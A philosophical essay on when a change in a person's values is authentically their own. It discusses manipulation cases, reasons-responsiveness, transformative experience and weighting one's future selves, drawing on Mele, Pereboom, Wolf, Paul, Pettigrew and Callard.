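Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents* relies on a more violent example, which Cyr recounts in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*. Sally was a self-centred and rather cruel teenager who worked hard on her character and became one of the kindest people on Earth. One night, psychologists replace her values with those of a killer while leaving her memory intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, sees no good reason not to kill him if she can get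 away with it, and does so that afternoon. When she falls asleep, the psychologists reverse their changes.

Cyr notes that Mele has dropped unsheddable values from his updated conditions. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025) restates the new version, which concerns responsibility for actions. A person is not responsible for an action if three conditions hold. First, for years her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values. Second, manipulators then transformed her values suddenly, radically and without her consent. Third, the new values either leave her unable to act otherwise, in the way Luther was, or are the only thing that enables her to act otherwise.

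Sally meets all of these conditions. Elsa doesn't, because none of her long-standing values ruled out listening to jazz, and the patient version of her cult did nothing suddenly. Mele wants to refute Frankfurt's view that history never matters, which takes only one good counterexample. But a condition tailored to overnight reversals leaves out most of the changes that worry people in real life, because those happen gradually.

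Mele gives the same verdict when the change is for the better. If the psychologists give the killer Sally's values and he spends the next day doing good works, Mele thinks he deserves no credit. Wenzel, in *Manipulated Agents*, shares both intuitions, though he admits that he sometimes loses sight of his intuitions while reading some of the legalistic definitions in this area. The matching verdicts suggest that people aren't excusing Sally merely because they dislike her new values, which matters for a process criterion.

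The end of Sally's bad day is harder for a historical account to explain. The psychologists restore her kindness while she sleeps, and the woman who went to bed would presumably have refused. The second operation bypasses her capacities as thoroughly as the first did, but most people would say the kindness is hers. The second exception in Mele's 1995 account explains why, because Sally earlier had attitudes that supported being kind. However, if she had once been content with her teenage cruelty, the exception would also cover secretly restoring her cruelty. She spent years getting rid of it, so having once held a value can't be enough to make its return authentic.

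Some philosophers don't accept that manipulation excuses Beth or Sally. In one of Mele's variants, Beth becomes a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that if this Beth maliciously injured someone, blaming her would be appropriate, because blame responds to the ill will an action shows and hers would be real. Talbert has a point about blame, since the injured person has good reason to resent her. But it doesn't follow that her ill will is authentic in the sense that matters here. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that our intuitions about such victims track their loss of autonomy, and that people can be responsible without being autonomous.

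### Agents with no past

If a value must have the right kind of history to be a person's own, someone with no history should have no values of her own. Mele tests this with Athena, what philosophers call an instant agent, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs, desires and values already in place. She can shed any of them at will. Mele sees no reason why she couldn't possess them autonomously, at least if such a being is possible.

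Mele also imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give the complete psychology of a real person, including false memories. They live for at most a minute after that. He is agnostic about whether a minuteling would be responsible for a decision it made in that minute.

One response is that instant agents are impossible. On Donald Davidson's view of thought, a being that came into existence as Athena does would at first have no thoughts, and so couldn't act. But that view is controversial, and Mele doesn't rely on it. Instead, he makes his historical requirement negative. It requires only that a person not have a past of a certain bad kind, so Athena meets it because she has no past.

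This reply works, and it also helps explain what went wrong for Beth. Suppose an instant agent begins life with exactly the psychology Beth has after the brainwashing. Neither of them chose to love work, but Beth had worked out other values for herself, and the brainwashers destroyed them. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a dispute over whether people react to a victim's lack of ultimate control over her actions or to damage to her psychological capacities. Neither explanation fits Beth very well, because Ann lacks ultimate control too, if anyone does, and Beth's capacities may be undamaged.

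### The values nobody chose

Children start with very few values of their own for anyone to override. Christman (1991) accepts that "no person is self-made", and this threatens a regress. If a person's values are authentic only when she forms them by reflecting with values that are already authentic, her first values can't be authentic, and neither can any she later bases on them.

Robert Noggle replies, in a 2005 essay on self-creation, that first values don't have to meet the standard for later ones. Early influences can't violate a child's self, because they create it. Once she has a self, later values are hers if they grow out of it in the right way. This stops the regress, but it seems to let parents instill any values they like. If they started early enough, they could raise a daughter to be incapable of disobedience without violating her self.

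In response to this problem, Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers argue in *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008) that parents and teachers may instil a value if doing so doesn't prevent the child from becoming an adult who is responsible for what she does. This allows them to teach a girl to be honest, but not to make her so afraid of disobeying that she could never act on her own judgement. The man in the previous section whose parents taught him to despise foreigners lost his contempt after working alongside some, so his parents had evidently left him able to revise it. His contempt at twenty was therefore probably his own. That result is unpleasant, but it is the right one for a process criterion. The main weakness of the approach is that we need a theory of responsible adulthood before we can apply it.

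Michael McKenna has suggested instead that it doesn't matter how children acquire their first values, because which ones they start with is "just dumb luck" either way. On his view, the content of the values matters, since some are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency. At least for children, this would replace a process criterion with one based partly on content.

Mele disagrees. He imagines Mickey, a very nice little boy who is just becoming responsible. One night manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Blaming him seems unfair, although he was never responsible for being nice. Mele thinks this is because Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he had a little control over his values. His explanation seems more plausible than McKenna's view, at least for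 a child of Mickey's age. It doesn't apply to a newborn, so Mele still needs an account like Noggle's for the very beginning.

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom has argued since 1995 that manipulation doesn't differ in principle from ordinary causation. Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* sets out Pereboom's four cases. In each, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons. He acts from his own character, wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, responds to reasons, and can grasp and apply moral ones.

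1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee the decision.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene afterwards.
3. Rigorous training at home and in his community made Plum selfish.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

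Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in one but not in the other, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. He thinks this is because factors beyond Plum's control determine the decision in every case. He adds that the neuroscientists' intentions are irrelevant, because Plum would be just as blameless if a machine that nobody designed had manipulated him.

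If the same reasoning applies to values, Daniel is in no better position than Elsa. In a deterministic world, his inkling about jazz, his friend and his patience all came from causes he didn't control.

Philosophers who take what McKenna calls the hard line accept that Plum may be responsible even in the button case. McKenna argues that someone who hasn't settled whether determinism rules out responsibility should be undecided about the ordinary Plum. If no two neighbouring cases differ in a relevant way, she should be undecided about the button case too. McKenna also appeals to new parents and religious converts who report radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled. De Marco and Cyr describe this appeal as softening the blow, since many people find it hard to believe that a manipulated killer is responsible.

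The cases of parents and converts show that a change can be a person's own even if she didn't see it coming. They are less useful for defending Beth's new values. A new father changes while he is awake and looking after a baby, and he can still object to the change on the basis of his old values, which Beth had no chance to do.

The soft line is to find a relevant difference between the cases. Buckareff argues that in the button case Plum isn't acting intentionally, because the causes of his decision run through the intentions of people who can guarantee the outcome. Matheson reports a similar argument by Kristin Demetriou, that Plum is not an agent when he acts in at least the first case. Even if both arguments are right, they don't cover the programmed Plum, whom nobody interferes with after his creation. An appeal to bypassing doesn't cover him either, since he had no capacities to bypass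 when the neuroscientists designed him. De Marco and Cyr describe this as a general worry about soft-line replies, because a critic can usually construct a new case that meets whatever condition the reply adds.

For authenticity, the best answer is probably to combine the two lines, which doesn't require determinism to be false. The programmed Plum's selfishness is his own in the same modest sense that anyone's first values are, provided that his makers left him able to revise it. We can accept this without reaching the same verdict about Beth. As Cyr explains, Mele argues that even if designed agents are responsible, it doesn't follow that victims of a radical reversal are, because the victims had characters of their own before they were manipulated. The third Plum's training raises a question about education, and Haji and Cuypers' test can at least be tried on it.

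The button case remains a problem for anyone who relies on bypassing. Suppose the neuroscientists pressed the button every morning for a year, until selfishness became one of Plum's lasting values. Beth was passive while the brainwashers worked, so it is easy to say that they bypassed her capacities. Plum, however, would have been deliberating the whole time, while the neuroscientists made selfish considerations count for a little more. Mele's definition doesn't settle whether they bypassed his reasoning or only influenced it, and a patient manipulator would have good reason to use this method.

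## Is a new value mine if I changed in response to reasons?

It is unclear whether a year of daily button presses would bypass Plum's reasoning, but it may be easier to say what would have happened if his reasons had been different. Suppose his friends had shown him how much his selfishness was hurting them. If he would have become just as selfish anyway, his deliberation made no difference to the outcome.

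Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to change one's attitudes or conduct when the reasons change. On this view, a change in values is a person's own if it responds to reasons and would have gone differently had the reasons been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two explanations of why someone who can't see her reasons might fail to govern herself. One is that doing something very badly can amount to not doing it at all. The other is that people generally want to do only what they could justify, so someone who unknowingly does what she couldn't justify hasn't really authorised it. The second explanation suits values better, because people who take up a value usually suppose that it is worth having and would be dismayed to learn that they would have taken it up even if it weren't.

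Most philosophers of autonomy begin with authenticity. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) instead begins with a person's capacity to track and pursue what genuinely matters. Knutzen observes that philosophers have developed this kind of view much further for moral responsibility than for autonomy, so the most useful case and the most precise theory are both about responsibility.

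### The dictator's son

The case comes from Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He receives a special education, follows his father around at work and grows up to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, to torture chambers or to their deaths on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer is a resounding yes.

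JoJo meets both Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. That can't be the whole explanation, since people with kind parents didn't choose their values either. Wolf therefore borrows the condition of sanity from criminal law, and understands it as the ability to know right from wrong and to appreciate the world for what it is. Unlike the child of kind parents, JoJo lacks this ability. Wolf extends the verdict, in part, to slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists whose societies gave them mistaken values they couldn't help having.

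Her argument relies on readers agreeing that JoJo isn't responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, found that their students needed a lot of coaching to reach this conclusion, so they surveyed university students. Each student read one of three versions of the story, with 30 students per version, and rated how blameworthy JoJo was from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 when the story left out his childhood and 4.77 when it included his childhood in a country cut off from the outside world. The third version adds a year abroad at 21, when JoJo sees leaders who treat their people with respect. Its average was 4.93, not significantly different from the second version's.

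The students evidently thought that JoJo's upbringing excused him only a little. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that he is ignorant rather than insane. He doesn't know that it is wrong to treat people with ill will, but that doesn't mean he couldn't learn it.

The survey was small, as Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge, and it measured judgments of blame, which can differ from judgments of authenticity. However, their distinction between not knowing and being unable to learn matters for judging values. A boy who has only ever heard his father's opinions may drop them as soon as he meets someone who disagrees. If JoJo comes home from his year abroad with his values entirely unchanged, that is some evidence that he can't learn, although one year may be too short to undo the effects of the previous twenty.

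### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give a more exact account of the ability JoJo may lack. They focus on the mechanism, their term for the process that actually leads to an action, such as ordinary practical reasoning. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if the mechanism is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

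Moderate responsiveness combines a strict requirement about recognising reasons (receptivity) with a lenient one about acting on them (reactivity). Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate the strict requirement with Eric, who recognises that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but wouldn't see $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason not to. He recognises one reason without understanding why it is a reason. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require a pattern of recognition, which must include some moral reasons and must make sense to an outsider who understands the person's values and beliefs.

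For reactivity, they require only one possible scenario in which the same mechanism would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Coates and Swenson imagine Marcia, who is depressed and breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport. She knows she ought to go. She would have left her flat if it had been on fire, or if a reliable caller had offered her a million dollars, so she meets this requirement. Michael McKenna thinks one scenario is too few. Coates and Swenson don't settle on a minimum, but they argue that responsibility comes in degrees, depending on how much the circumstances would have to change for the person to react. Their other character, Thomas, breaks the same promise because a favourite film is on television. It would presumably have taken much less to make him go, which makes him more blameworthy than Marcia.

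The remaining condition is that the mechanism must be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people make a kind of mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as the agents of what it produces. People don't have to do this separately for every action.

### From actions to values

This theory needs several changes before we can use it to judge how someone's values formed. First, an action usually happens at a particular time, but a value may take years to form. The whole process therefore has to respond to reasons, not just a single afternoon of clear thinking.

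The relevant reasons are also different, because they must bear on whether the thing is worth caring about. A million dollars is a good reason for Marcia to leave her flat. If someone offered Elsa a million dollars to stop loving jazz, she would have a reason to *want* to stop, but she wouldn't have learned anything about jazz.

One scenario in which a person would give up a value is also not enough to show that they respond to reasons. It may show that Marcia had enough control to deserve some blame, but a person might drop a value in one extraordinary situation and otherwise hold it regardless of the evidence. For example, Elsa might give up jazz only if it gave her seizures.

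Finally, an outsider who judges whether a person's pattern of reasons makes sense has to know which of her values to judge it by. If he uses her new values, the change will help to justify itself. He should therefore start from the values she had before the change and follow the change step by step.

With these alterations, a change of values that happens through some process is a person's own if:

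1. With the process held fixed, she would have recognised a range of considerations for and against the new value, in a pattern that someone who knew her earlier values and beliefs could follow.
2. In a good number of the situations where those considerations told strongly against the value, she would not have come to hold it, or would have held it less firmly.
3. She accepts this kind of process as one of the ways in which her own mind changes.

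The third condition has the familiar problem that a cult could teach its members to accept its methods, so telling authentic change from corruption has to depend mostly on the first two.

Daniel passes the test because, if jazz had turned out to be as dull as it first seemed, he would have told his friend so and stopped going to concerts.

If Elsa's cult had venerated polka or the sound of car alarms instead of jazz, the same drugs and techniques would have made her love that, so nothing about the music affected the outcome. She therefore fails the test even if she could leave the cult and lose interest within a few months, a possibility that Mele's conditions didn't settle. She also fails if the cult uses no drugs and first teaches her devotion to a teacher, because she would have loved whatever the teacher praised. Her devotion would be less of a problem if the teacher were a good judge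 of music who could be wrong and would admit it. Her taste would then depend indirectly on the quality of the music, as a student's often does at first.

Finley's case depends on whether the videos would have worked equally well for any kind of music. The company that runs the recommender could test this by showing similar users equally enthusiastic videos about polka. If they became obsessed with polka just as quickly, Finley probably wasn't responding to jazz. This evidence would come from other users, so it wouldn't be conclusive, but it would be better than guessing how Finley would have felt on learning about the recommender.

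If the neuroscientists would have pressed harder whenever Plum wavered, no reason could have changed the outcome, and his selfishness isn't his own. But if they only gave selfish considerations a fixed amount of extra weight, strong enough reasons would still have stopped him. Coates and Swenson's idea of degrees applies here, since the more weight the neuroscientists added, the stronger those reasons would have had to be, and the less the change was Plum's.

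### The magistrate's premises

The test doesn't yet specify whether a person must respond to the reasons that actually exist or only to her own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats these as two theories of autonomy. On the second, which it associates with Christman and Mele, people govern themselves if they can evaluate their motives in light of their other beliefs and desires and adjust those motives accordingly, even if many of their beliefs about what they have reason to do are false.

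Suppose a magistrate believes that people from certain families matter less than everyone else. He used to pity their children when he sent the parents to prison, but over several years he comes to think that this pity is inconsistent with his principles. He checks his reasoning for mistakes, discusses it with colleagues, and gradually stops caring about the children. If a colleague had found a flaw in his reasoning, he would have kept his pity.

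The magistrate responds to his own reasoning, so on the second theory his new severity is his own. On the first theory it probably isn't. The children's suffering was a reason to keep pitying them, but careful reasoning made him worse at noticing what mattered. If nothing could have made him see their suffering as a reason for pity, he is in much the same position as JoJo.

The two theories agree more often when the mistaken premise is factual. Suppose the magistrate had instead believed that criminality is inherited, but would have changed his mind if he had learned that children from these families did no worse than others when they grew up elsewhere. He would then meet the standard of both theories, even though his belief was false.

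A less monstrous example is Thomas Hill's deferential wife, whom Knutzen discusses. She is devoted to serving her husband and tends not to form interests, values and ideals of her own. She is proud to live this way, and her reasoning may be consistent. But she would come to value sailing if he took it up and stop if he gave it up, because her values respond to very little besides his preferences. Some philosophers count her as autonomous because she defers voluntarily, while others think autonomy also requires independence of mind. A theory based on responsiveness to reasons explains what troubles the second group, without implying that anyone is dominating her.

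Such a theory can also explain what is wrong with brainwashing, which a list of bad methods can't do. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that, on this view, the harmful influences are those that make a person's reasoning less sensitive to the reasons there are.

A difficulty with this view is that it requires us to know what reasons there are. Nearly everyone will agree that the magistrate is missing one. But people disagree about whether loyalty matters more than ambition, or piety more than independence, so they would disagree about whose changes are authentic. Wolf's own view depends heavily on the content of values. According to a review of her later book *Freedom Within Reason*, she makes responsibility depend on the ability to act in accordance with right reasons, the true and the good. A person who can't help being good has this ability, but a person who can't help being bad lacks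 it. If we applied the same rule to changes of value, we would accept an irresistible push towards kindness and reject an equally irresistible push towards cruelty. Whether there are correct values at all is a separate dispute, discussed later.

A compromise would require that a person be able to respond to facts and experience, including experience of how other people's lives go, but not that she draw the right conclusion about what is valuable. The magistrate would then have to be able to take in what happens to the children. If he visits them, listens to them and still doesn't care, his severity is his own, though it makes him a worse man. If his principles have made him unable to listen, it is reasonable to doubt that the change was fully his.

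### Love, grief and conversion

Many changes that seem entirely authentic involve no reasoning. People don't fall in love because of an argument. A widower who stops caring about promotion and starts caring about his friends may not have learned any new fact, since he always knew that people die. Some converts describe a single evening after which everything looked different. Even Daniel came to love jazz by listening to a lot of it, not by reasoning, and repeated listening can make people fond of tunes with no merit.

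A reasons-responsiveness test that required explicit reasoning would disqualify all of these changes, but emotions can respond to reasons too. Fear, for example, usually responds to danger and fades when the danger turns out to be imaginary. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds that he can't. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder drew attention to cases of this type, and Faraci and Shoemaker mention them as examples of a person who seems to deserve praise for an act that doesn't appear to come from his real self. A natural explanation is that Huck's affection responds to something about Jim that Huck's principles leave out. If Huck later comes to value Jim's freedom because of that affection, his new value is a response to a reason he couldn't have stated.

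Daniel's weeks of listening can be a response to reasons in the same way. The qualities of the music affected him directly, and he didn't need an argument that they were good. His early inkling is what Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, one based on a partial grasp of a value he didn't yet fully hold. If his fondness came only from repetition, he would have grown equally fond of anything his friend played him, and he would do no better on the test than Elsa.

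The same comparison distinguishes some conversions from others. One person becomes a Quaker after spending years among Quakers and seeing how patiently they treat each other when they disagree. Another joins a church on the fourth night of a retreat where nobody has slept, and would have joined any group that ran the retreat. Neither converted because of an argument, but only the first person's change depended on what the faith is like.

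The widower's case is harder to judge. His wife's death may have made him take seriously a fact he had known but ignored, in which case grief made him more receptive to reasons. But grief can also make everything seem worthless for a time. If he can still respond to other things that matter, such as a daughter who needs his help, that suggests the first explanation.

Love is probably the hardest case for this reply. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Titania falls in love with Bottom because a potion makes her love whatever she sees on waking. She isn't responding to anything about Bottom, so her love fails the test. But a new father would also have loved whichever baby was born to him, and few people would say his love isn't his own. And a woman who loves her husband for his kindness doesn't replace him when she meets a kinder man.

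One answer is that these people respond to a relationship rather than to someone's qualities. The father loves the baby because it is his child, and the woman has shared twenty years with her husband but not with the kinder man. Her love might still fade if she discovered that her husband had hidden years of cruelty to other people. Titania had no relationship with Bottom before the potion took effect. The relationship has to come before the love, because if loving someone were itself a sufficient reason for the love, every love would count as a response to reasons.

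This seems right about marriages and friendships. It is less convincing about a man on his first day as a father, whose feelings may owe as much to hormones and exhaustion as to recognizing that the child is his. Frankfurt held that love creates reasons rather than responding to them, and he may be right about parents. If so, responsiveness to reasons is good evidence that a value is one's own, but some values can be one's own without being responsive to reasons.

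### Nothing but the truth

People who respond to reasons very well also pose a problem for this criterion. Owen has always believed that his country should welcome foreigners. A news app starts showing him one story a day about a violent crime committed by a foreigner. Every story is accurate. Owen checks several and would ignore any that turned out to be false. After a year he cares much more about order and much less about hospitality.

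Suppose that a million foreigners live in Owen's country, and that foreigners and natives both commit one violent crime per thousand people per year. Foreigners then commit 1,000 violent crimes a year, and the app needs only 365. If foreigners were half as violent as natives, they would still commit 500, so Owen would have seen the same number of stories and would very likely have changed in the same way.

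Whether Owen passes the test depends on what we count as the mechanism that changed him. If it is only his own thinking, he passes, because he responds sensibly to what he reads and would have responded differently to different stories. If it also includes the app's selection of stories, he fails, because the outcome would have been the same across a wide range of possible facts. Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires us to hold the mechanism fixed, but it is not obvious whether Owen's mechanism includes the app's selection.

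Including the selection seems better, since otherwise anyone misled by carefully chosen truths would pass the test. But everyone's evidence is selected by someone. Daniel's friend presumably played him the best jazz she knew, and would have done so even if most jazz were terrible. His change still seems authentic, probably because jazz can be worth loving for its best examples, however much bad jazz there is. Owen's new attitude, however, depends on how foreigners *typically* behave, which a collection of the worst cases doesn't show.

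If Owen learned how the app chose its stories, he could work out that each one was almost no evidence about foreigners in general. A person who would reconsider on learning this is more responsive to reasons than one who wouldn't, and the test should count that in his favor. But this ability is of little use to Owen if he never learns how the stories were chosen, and he has no particular reason to investigate an app that has never shown him anything false.

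Owen may instead have only a false belief about how dangerous foreigners are, and his values may not have changed. In that case, the full crime figures should restore his old attitude. If he accepts the figures and still cares less about hospitality than he used to, his values have changed, and correcting the belief that changed them is no longer enough to change them back.

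## Can I endorse a change in my values before it happens?

Once Owen cares less about hospitality, there is little point in asking him whether the news app harmed him, because he will answer by his new values. It would have been better to ask him a year earlier. If he could have agreed to the change then, understanding what he was agreeing to, we wouldn't have to rely on what he thinks of it now. Advance permission settles many other cases, and it is what separates surgery from assault. But in *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people facing the largest changes can't know in advance what they would be agreeing to, which is a serious difficulty for relying on advance permission.

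### Dracula's offer

Paul introduces the problem with a story, which she retells in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul 2019). Dracula offers a woman a single chance to become a vampire. She has prepared by touring castles in Romania, where his charming minions think the choice is easy. A friend tells her he has already accepted, though the thought of drinking blood used to disgust him. He is sure she will be very happy, but admits that only a vampire can understand what is good about it. By midnight she knows as much about being a vampire as any human can, but she still doesn't know what it is like.

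She also has reasons to distrust the vampires who recommend their life to her. Vampires have a reputation for being manipulative, and Dracula's kiss may have twisted what they want. The second worry applies even if they are sincere, since all of them have already been kissed. Elsa's fellow cult members would recommend jazz in the same way.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person learns from it what something is like and couldn't have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian for the first time. Someone who has only heard that the fruit smells of dead rats doesn't know what eating it is like or whether she will enjoy it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or her sense of who she is. A transformative experience, in Paul's strict sense, is both.

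Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies this to parenthood. She starts from Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul adds that Mary can't predict her own reaction. Red might delight or frighten her, so she can't put a value on seeing it. Paul thinks someone deciding whether to have a first child is in the same position:

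1. A person who decides by the standard method picks the option with the highest expected value, so she has to estimate how good each outcome would be.
2. If she decides on the basis of what being a parent would be like for her, the value of that outcome depends on feelings and desires she would acquire by having the child.
3. She can't know what these would be like until she has them.
4. She therefore can't estimate the value, and a choice on this basis isn't rational.

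The argument applies equally to remaining childless, since she doesn't know what she would be missing. Even if somebody could give her the number, becoming a parent would probably change the preferences it is supposed to measure.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman points out that someone may have helped to raise a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Paul answers that such a person may already have had the relevant experience, in which case parenthood wouldn't be transformative for her. This reply protects Paul's argument but narrows it, because the argument no longer applies to everyone without children.

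Another reply is that people can know an experience's value without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks into it has a good experience that they can't describe, so it seems rational to look. Similarly, Harman argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) that a woman who can't imagine what motherhood is like can still decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what others tell her about its value.

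Paul responds that such a decision wouldn't be authentic, because in a choice this personal the person should assign the value herself. Many people seem to share her concern. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) gave participants stories in which careful deliberation and intuition recommended different choices, such as two possible partners, one of whom was the better match on paper. Participants leaned strongly towards the partner intuition recommended, and they favoured intuition in choices they thought involved authenticity. But intuition is probably at least as easy to manipulate as deliberation.

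The mystery box is a fair reply to Paul's claim about rationality, but it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about corruption. If the box worked by making people delighted with whatever they found inside, everyone who had looked would recommend it just as warmly.

Paul's own solution is that a person can choose parenthood because she wants to discover what it is like and who she will become, even though she can't choose it for what it will be like. Paul calls this revelation. Someone who would rather not make the discovery can equally well refuse. Critics object that a child deserves parents with better motives than curiosity, and that a wish for discovery doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative options. It doesn't help to identify corruption either, because a person could join Elsa's cult to discover who she would become, and joining would satisfy that wish.

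### Opting, converting and drifting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit was working on such choices about thirty years before Paul's book appeared. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or outer space. She thinks decision theory likewise fits only middle-sized decisions.

In the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* distinguished opting from converting and drifting. A person opts when she knowingly makes an irreversible decision that will change the core of who she is. Roughly, a new outlook takes hold of a convert, while someone who drifts changes just as much, but by small steps and without ever facing a big decision.

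Advance consent only makes sense for people who opt for a change in their values. Saul had no chance to consider his conversion on the road to Damascus before it happened, and the hospice worker who gradually came to value patience never faced a decision about it. Requiring advance consent therefore means rejecting nearly all conversion and drifting, including the cases that seem most admirable.

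Ullmann-Margalit suggests that even if people can't make big decisions rationally, they can make them reasonably, by taking smaller steps that are easier to reverse. For example, a couple might live together before they marry. This is good advice about marriage, but smaller steps also make opting more like drifting. The patient version of Elsa's cult moved slowly too, and she could have left after any of the early lessons. Small steps protect her only if she sometimes compares her values with the ones she started with, while she still remembers why the difference would have bothered her.

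### Weighing one self against another

A person who can roughly predict how she would feel after a change still has to decide how much those feelings should count now. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes facing this question when deciding whether to adopt a child. He answered it by treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. Each self gets a weight, and the value of an option is the weighted average of the values that the selves assign to it.

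Here is an invented example. Changing is worth 2 to a woman's present self and 9 to the self she would become, while staying as she is would be worth 6 to both. Let *w* be the present self's weight, so that the changed self's weight is 1 − *w*. Then:

- Changing scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*.
- Staying scores 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6.

Changing is the better choice only if 9 − 7*w* is greater than 6, so *w* must be below 3/7, or about 0.43. If both selves count equally, changing scores 5.5 and she should stay. If the changed self counts twice as much as the present one, changing scores about 6.7 and she should change.

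She may also be unsure which self she would become. Pettigrew's method deals with this uncertainty by using evidence about how other people have changed. If four in five people like her end up rating the change at 9 and the fifth rates it at 1, her changed self's average rating falls to 7.4. The method would then favor changing only if her present self's weight were below about 0.26.

All of this assumes that the two selves' numbers are on the same scale. Halving every number a self assigns doesn't change which options it prefers. But halving the changed self's numbers in the first example, to 4.5 for changing and 3 for staying, would lower the threshold from 3/7 to 3/11. Pettigrew proposes a way of matching the scales. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul questions his assumption that such comparisons are meaningful and objects that he treats a person's future selves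 as if they were other people.

The arithmetic doesn't determine the weights, and the obvious ways of setting them have awkward results. The woman could weight each self by how long it will last. If she is thirty, her present values might then count for very little against fifty years of later ones, and a manipulator could give a value more weight by making it permanent. She could instead give more weight to selves that resemble her present one. That would reduce the influence of a brainwashed self, but it would also reduce the influence of the devoted father a committed bachelor might become.

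A manipulator can also alter the ratings. Suppose he makes the changed self rate the change at 90 instead of 9. Changing then scores 90 − 88*w*, which is greater than 6 as long as *w* is below about 0.95, so the present self could have nine-tenths of the weight and still lose. Capping every self's ratings would limit this, but the approval he manufactured would still count in favor of the change.

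A milder version of the problem arises with nudges, which are policies that steer people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another, such as pension schemes that enrol everyone who doesn't opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges that make people better off by their own judgement. Paul and Sunstein object that this test often gives the wrong answer when a nudge changes people's values, because they may approve of it afterwards only because their values changed. Pettigrew takes up this objection and proposes a test that weights the values of the person's different selves, so the later self's values are no longer the only ones that count.

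We could give a manipulated self no weight, which seems right when we are deciding whether to create it. But we would already need to know which selves are products of manipulation, so we can't use the weights to find out. Zero would also be the wrong weight later, since anyone deciding how to treat Elsa twenty years after she left the cult has to consider what she cares about now.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have written at length about how changing preferences bear on rational choice, but hardly at all about how they bear on autonomy. It might be rational for a woman to choose a change that her later self will love, yet still be unclear whether the new values are her own.

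### Learning to value something

According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard's 2018 book rejects an assumption shared by Paul and Ullmann-Margalit that a person makes a single decision to be changed, after which the change unfolds by itself. Callard thinks this is wrong even about parenthood. As Thomason's review explains, prospective parents imagine having children, learn what they can, and watch how other people's children behave. Their decision to go ahead is one point in a much longer process.

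Callard uses "aspiration" to mean the effort to acquire a new value. Aspirants act on proleptic reasons, such as Daniel's inkling about jazz, and they know their grasp of the value is still inadequate. Part of Daniel's reason for going to a second concert is something he already cares about, perhaps his friend's company. The rest is the worth of the music, which he can't yet appreciate. His friend's company might be enough to get him to the concert, but it wouldn't explain why he tries so hard to stay awake.

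This is a good answer to Paul's problem, at least for gradual changes. Daniel doesn't need to know at the start what loving jazz will be like. He only needs to understand enough to take the next step, and each step improves his understanding. He endorses the change repeatedly as it happens, and he can stop if he finds nothing worthwhile in jazz.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of the book, argues that Callard's aspirants don't desire what they pursue and only respect it intellectually. It also argues that a proleptic reason combines a reason the person has with one she doesn't have, when Callard could simply have said that the person partly grasps a reason. The criticism seems fair as a point about terminology. But Daniel is still the one following up his inkling, whether it is a special kind of reason or an ordinary one that he half understands.

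Even if Elsa had a proleptic reason for starting, that wouldn't make the rest of the process hers. Suppose she also began with an inkling, and joined the cult because its members seemed to hear something in the music that she couldn't. She would have been an aspirant on the first evening, but not after the drugs took over, because what she noticed in the music would no longer have affected what she came to value.

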